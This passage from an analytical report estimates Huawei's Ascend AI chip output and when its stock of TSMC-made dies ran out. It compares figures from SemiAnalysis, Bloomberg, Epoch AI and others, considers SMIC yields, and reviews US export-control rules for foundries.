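Bloomberg's sources gave lower numbers for the 910C. In September 2025 they said that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 in 2026, roughly double the 2025 level (Gulf News, *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*). That implies about 300,000 in 2025, less than half of SemiAnalysis's projection. The sources also said that Huawei would raise output across the whole Ascend line from a maximum of 1 million dies in 2025 to as many as 1.6 million in 2026 (Asia Business Daily, *Huawei to Double Advanced AI Chip Production Next Year*). These projections include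 dies already in Huawei's inventory, as IEEE ComSoc noted in its summary, so they don't measure SMIC's output.

| Source | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | – | Up to 200,000 chips | – |
| Patel and colleagues | 507,000 chips | 805,000 chips, including 653,000 910Cs | Under 1 million chips without more foreign HBM |
| Wall Street Journal | – | Over 800,000 chips | 1.5 million chips |
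| Mizuho | – | Over 700,000 chips | – |
| Bloomberg | – | About 300,000 910Cs; up to 1 million dies in total | About 600,000 910Cs; up to 1.6 million dies in total |
| Epoch AI | – | 800,000 chips | 1.5 million chips, including 430,000 910Cs |

The three estimates near 800,000 may share sources. Epoch AI, for example, takes several of its other inputs from SemiAnalysis. Bloomberg's figures clearly conflict with SemiAnalysis's. The 2025 chips in SemiAnalysis's figures would require 1.46 million dies even if none failed in packaging.

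CFR attributes to SemiAnalysis a much lower figure of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025. CFR may have mixed up the years. In the September article, 250,000 to 300,000 is the number of 910Cs that Huawei could make in 2026 using memory only from CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer.

### When the dies would have run out

This new estimate of when the dies ran out starts from SemiAnalysis's chip counts. If every Ascend shipped in 2024 was a 910B, Huawei used 507,000 dies for that year's output. Adding the 1.46 million for 2025 gives a total of 1.97 million. If a quarter of the 910Cs failed in packaging in 2025, Huawei had to start about 870,000 to finish 653,000, and the total rises to 2.4 million dies.

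If none of those dies came from SMIC, a stock of two million would have run out at the end of 2025, or around October after counting packaging losses. A stock of 2.9 million would have had 0.5 to 0.9 million dies left at the end of 2025. At that year's rate of use, they would have lasted another three to eight months, until between April and August 2026.

Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out within nine months of September 2025, or by about June 2026. That date is expected to fall within the range because the range is based on their die count and output figures.

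The stock could have run out somewhat sooner than this. Some of the 2024 chips were probably 910Cs, each of which takes an extra die, and some 910Bs must have failed in packaging. The calculation also leaves out any TSMC dies in the 910Bs that Huawei was already selling in 2023.

Bloomberg's figures point to a later date. If Huawei used 507,000 dies in 2024 and no more than 1 million in 2025, a stock of 2 million would have left it with at least 0.5 million at the end of 2025, and a stock of 2.9 million with at least 1.4 million. Making 600,000 910Cs in 2026 would take 1.2 million dies before any losses. At that rate, the smaller stock would have lasted until about June 2026 and the larger one through the end of the year.

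### How much SMIC added

Each SMIC die that Huawei used let it save a TSMC die for later. The main dispute is over SMIC's die yield. CSIS's source put it at about 20 percent in early 2025, and the figure of 16 working dies per wafer is based on that yield. On February 24, 2025, the Financial Times reported that the yield had risen to about 40 percent, citing two anonymous people. CSIS's industry sources said this was wrong. Mizuho estimated about 30 percent.

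Allen suggested that the Financial Times's sources might have counted dies that work with reduced performance, while his own sources counted only fully functional ones. If so, both figures could be right, and the higher one may be more useful for estimating how long the stock lasted, since Huawei evidently uses some imperfect dies in 910Bs.

SemiAnalysis's forecast for SMIC is harder to interpret. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to produce "1M 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs" in 2025, though there wouldn't be enough memory to turn them all into finished products. Taken literally, that is 1.5 million chips containing 2.5 million dies. But they also estimated that Huawei could have made only 1.175 million Ascends that year, even with dies from both foundries and unlimited memory. The forecast makes more sense as 1.5 million dies, which is also the number CFR attributes to SemiAnalysis.

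Even 1.5 million looks high, because at a 20 percent yield SMIC would need about 94,000 wafers, or 39 percent of a year's output at the rate CSIS reported. At a 40 percent yield it would need half as many. SMIC was expanding, and CSIS's sources said it was aiming for 50,000 7-nanometre wafers a month by the end of 2025. But Patel and colleagues themselves wrote that SMIC gave Ascend dies a relatively small share of its capacity because phone processors were better business.

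The table shows how many TSMC dies would have remained at the end of 2025, based on SemiAnalysis's output figures. The middle row assumes that the Commerce Department's 200,000 chips were all 910Cs with SMIC dies. The ranges reflect the two assumptions about packaging losses.

| SMIC dies used by the end of 2025 | Left from 2.0 million TSMC dies | Left from 2.9 million TSMC dies |
|---|---|---|
| None | Almost none | 0.5–0.9 million |
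| 0.4 million | 0–0.4 million | 0.9–1.3 million |
| 1.5 million | 1.1–1.5 million | 2.0–2.4 million |

The bottom row is unlikely, because it assumes that Huawei used every die in SemiAnalysis's forecast for SMIC. Patel and colleagues expected many of those dies to go unused for lack of memory. They also wrote that Huawei relied on the TSMC stock through 2024 and 2025. Their two forecasts are compatible if Huawei used its TSMC dies first and let SMIC's accumulate. The TSMC stock would then have shrunk about as fast as in the top row.

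Some observers doubt that SMIC contributed much. CFR suggested in December 2025 that TSMC might have made nearly all, or even all, of the 910B and 910C dies. It argued that Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950, would have less processing power than the 910C, which could mean that Huawei was struggling to make advanced chips in China. In February 2026 Huizenga said it was "unclear whether Huawei has produced any AI chips without that smuggled stockpile", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks*. He relied on public reporting and offered no new evidence.

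### What happened in 2026

Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 helps test the claim that SMIC made few or none of the older dies. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 430,000 910Cs that year, using leftover and smuggled memory. Those chips would contain 860,000 dies. Adding the 1.97 million dies in the chips SemiAnalysis estimates for 2024 and 2025 brings the total to 2.83 million, just within a supply of 2.9 million.

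But that leaves almost no room for packaging failures. At the 80 percent packaging yield that Epoch AI assumes, Huawei would need 3.5 million dies over the three years, about 630,000 more than TSMC supplied on the highest published count. If TSMC supplied only two million, the shortfall would be about 1.5 million. So either SMIC made several hundred thousand working dies for the older chips, or the output estimates are too high. Even at a 20 percent yield, SMIC could have made 630,000 dies by using about 1,600 wafers a month throughout 2025 and 2026.

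Epoch AI models Huawei's stockpile as fully used up in 2026, but its calculation tracks memory, not logic dies. If memory ran out first, Huawei could still have TSMC dies that it lacks the memory to finish.

Huawei can't use those dies in its newer products. The Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, and Epoch AI expects them to come mainly from SMIC. The dies are probably smaller to improve yield. At a defect rate that gives a 665-square-millimetre die a 20 percent yield, a 400-square-millimetre die would yield about 38 percent. This may also explain the drop in performance that CFR noticed. Huawei may have accepted a weaker chip because SMIC makes large dies poorly, which is consistent with SMIC having made some.

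The 950 also reduces Huawei's dependence on foreign memory. SemiAnalysis had predicted that Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026 unless it got more foreign HBM. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million is higher largely because it includes 750,000 950PRs, which probably use slower memory made in China. Another 320,000 are 950DTs, which use either Chinese-made or smuggled HBM. By this estimate, fewer than a third of Huawei's 2026 chips could contain TSMC-made Ascend dies.

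Liang (2026) reports in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that the chip was already sold out there by late August 2026. In September, Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips globally because it couldn't meet demand at home, Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Both reports are consistent with a shrinking supply of 910Cs, whether from a shortage of dies or of memory, but strong demand could also explain them.

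Huawei has given one number that bears on total output. At its annual conference in September 2026, it said that customers had deployed more than 1,000 of its 910C "supernodes", according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each has 384 chips, as in the system that Huawei's engineers described in 2025, they contain at least 384,000 910Cs, or 768,000 dies. The count leaves out 910Cs in other systems and those still in warehouses. It is only weak evidence against the Commerce Department's figure, because making 200,000 chips a year would have yielded nearly 350,000 by then.

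### Whether Huawei got more dies from TSMC

All of these dates assume that TSMC's deliveries ended in 2024. In January 2025 the US government tried to prevent further deliveries with the foundry due diligence rule. Before the rule, a customer could lie to a foundry about a chip's specifications and who would use it. Now a foundry must presume that any chip made with 16-nanometre-class or more advanced technology is a restricted AI chip that needs a licence for export anywhere in the world. There are exceptions, including for approved chip designers. CSIS warned that an approved company could still be tempted to order dies and pass them to Huawei.

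The rule's legal status became uncertain within months. Its worldwide licence requirement had first appeared in another regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS said in May 2025 it would not enforce. Moolenaar explained in an August 2026 letter to Kessler, published by the House Select Committee on China, that foundries could conclude the due diligence rule had lapsed too, and might then ship dies to unapproved designers outside China without checking them. BIS issued guidance on May 31, 2026 confirming that companies headquartered in China still needed licences wherever they operated. But FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the guidance did not mention due diligence by chip producers.

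Senator Warren said in July 2026 that the loophole "remains open today" and cited reporting that it might be letting an unknown number of advanced chips reach China (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Moolenaar, however, wrote that, to his committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had followed the rule since it took effect. He asked BIS to confirm that the rule still applied and to brief his staff by August 31 on whether the agency had found any diversion.

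There is no public evidence that Huawei received new Ascend dies after 2024. In April 2025 SemiAnalysis published a rumour about another intermediary, which was unverified at the time. In September Patel and colleagues alleged that Huawei was still using shell companies to get network switches and server processors from TSMC. If that is true, it indirectly helps Ascend production by freeing capacity at SMIC.

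By then, Huawei may have needed HBM more than additional logic dies. According to Patel and colleagues, China asked the United States in 2025 trade talks to relax its controls on HBM, but did not ask for more access to TSMC.
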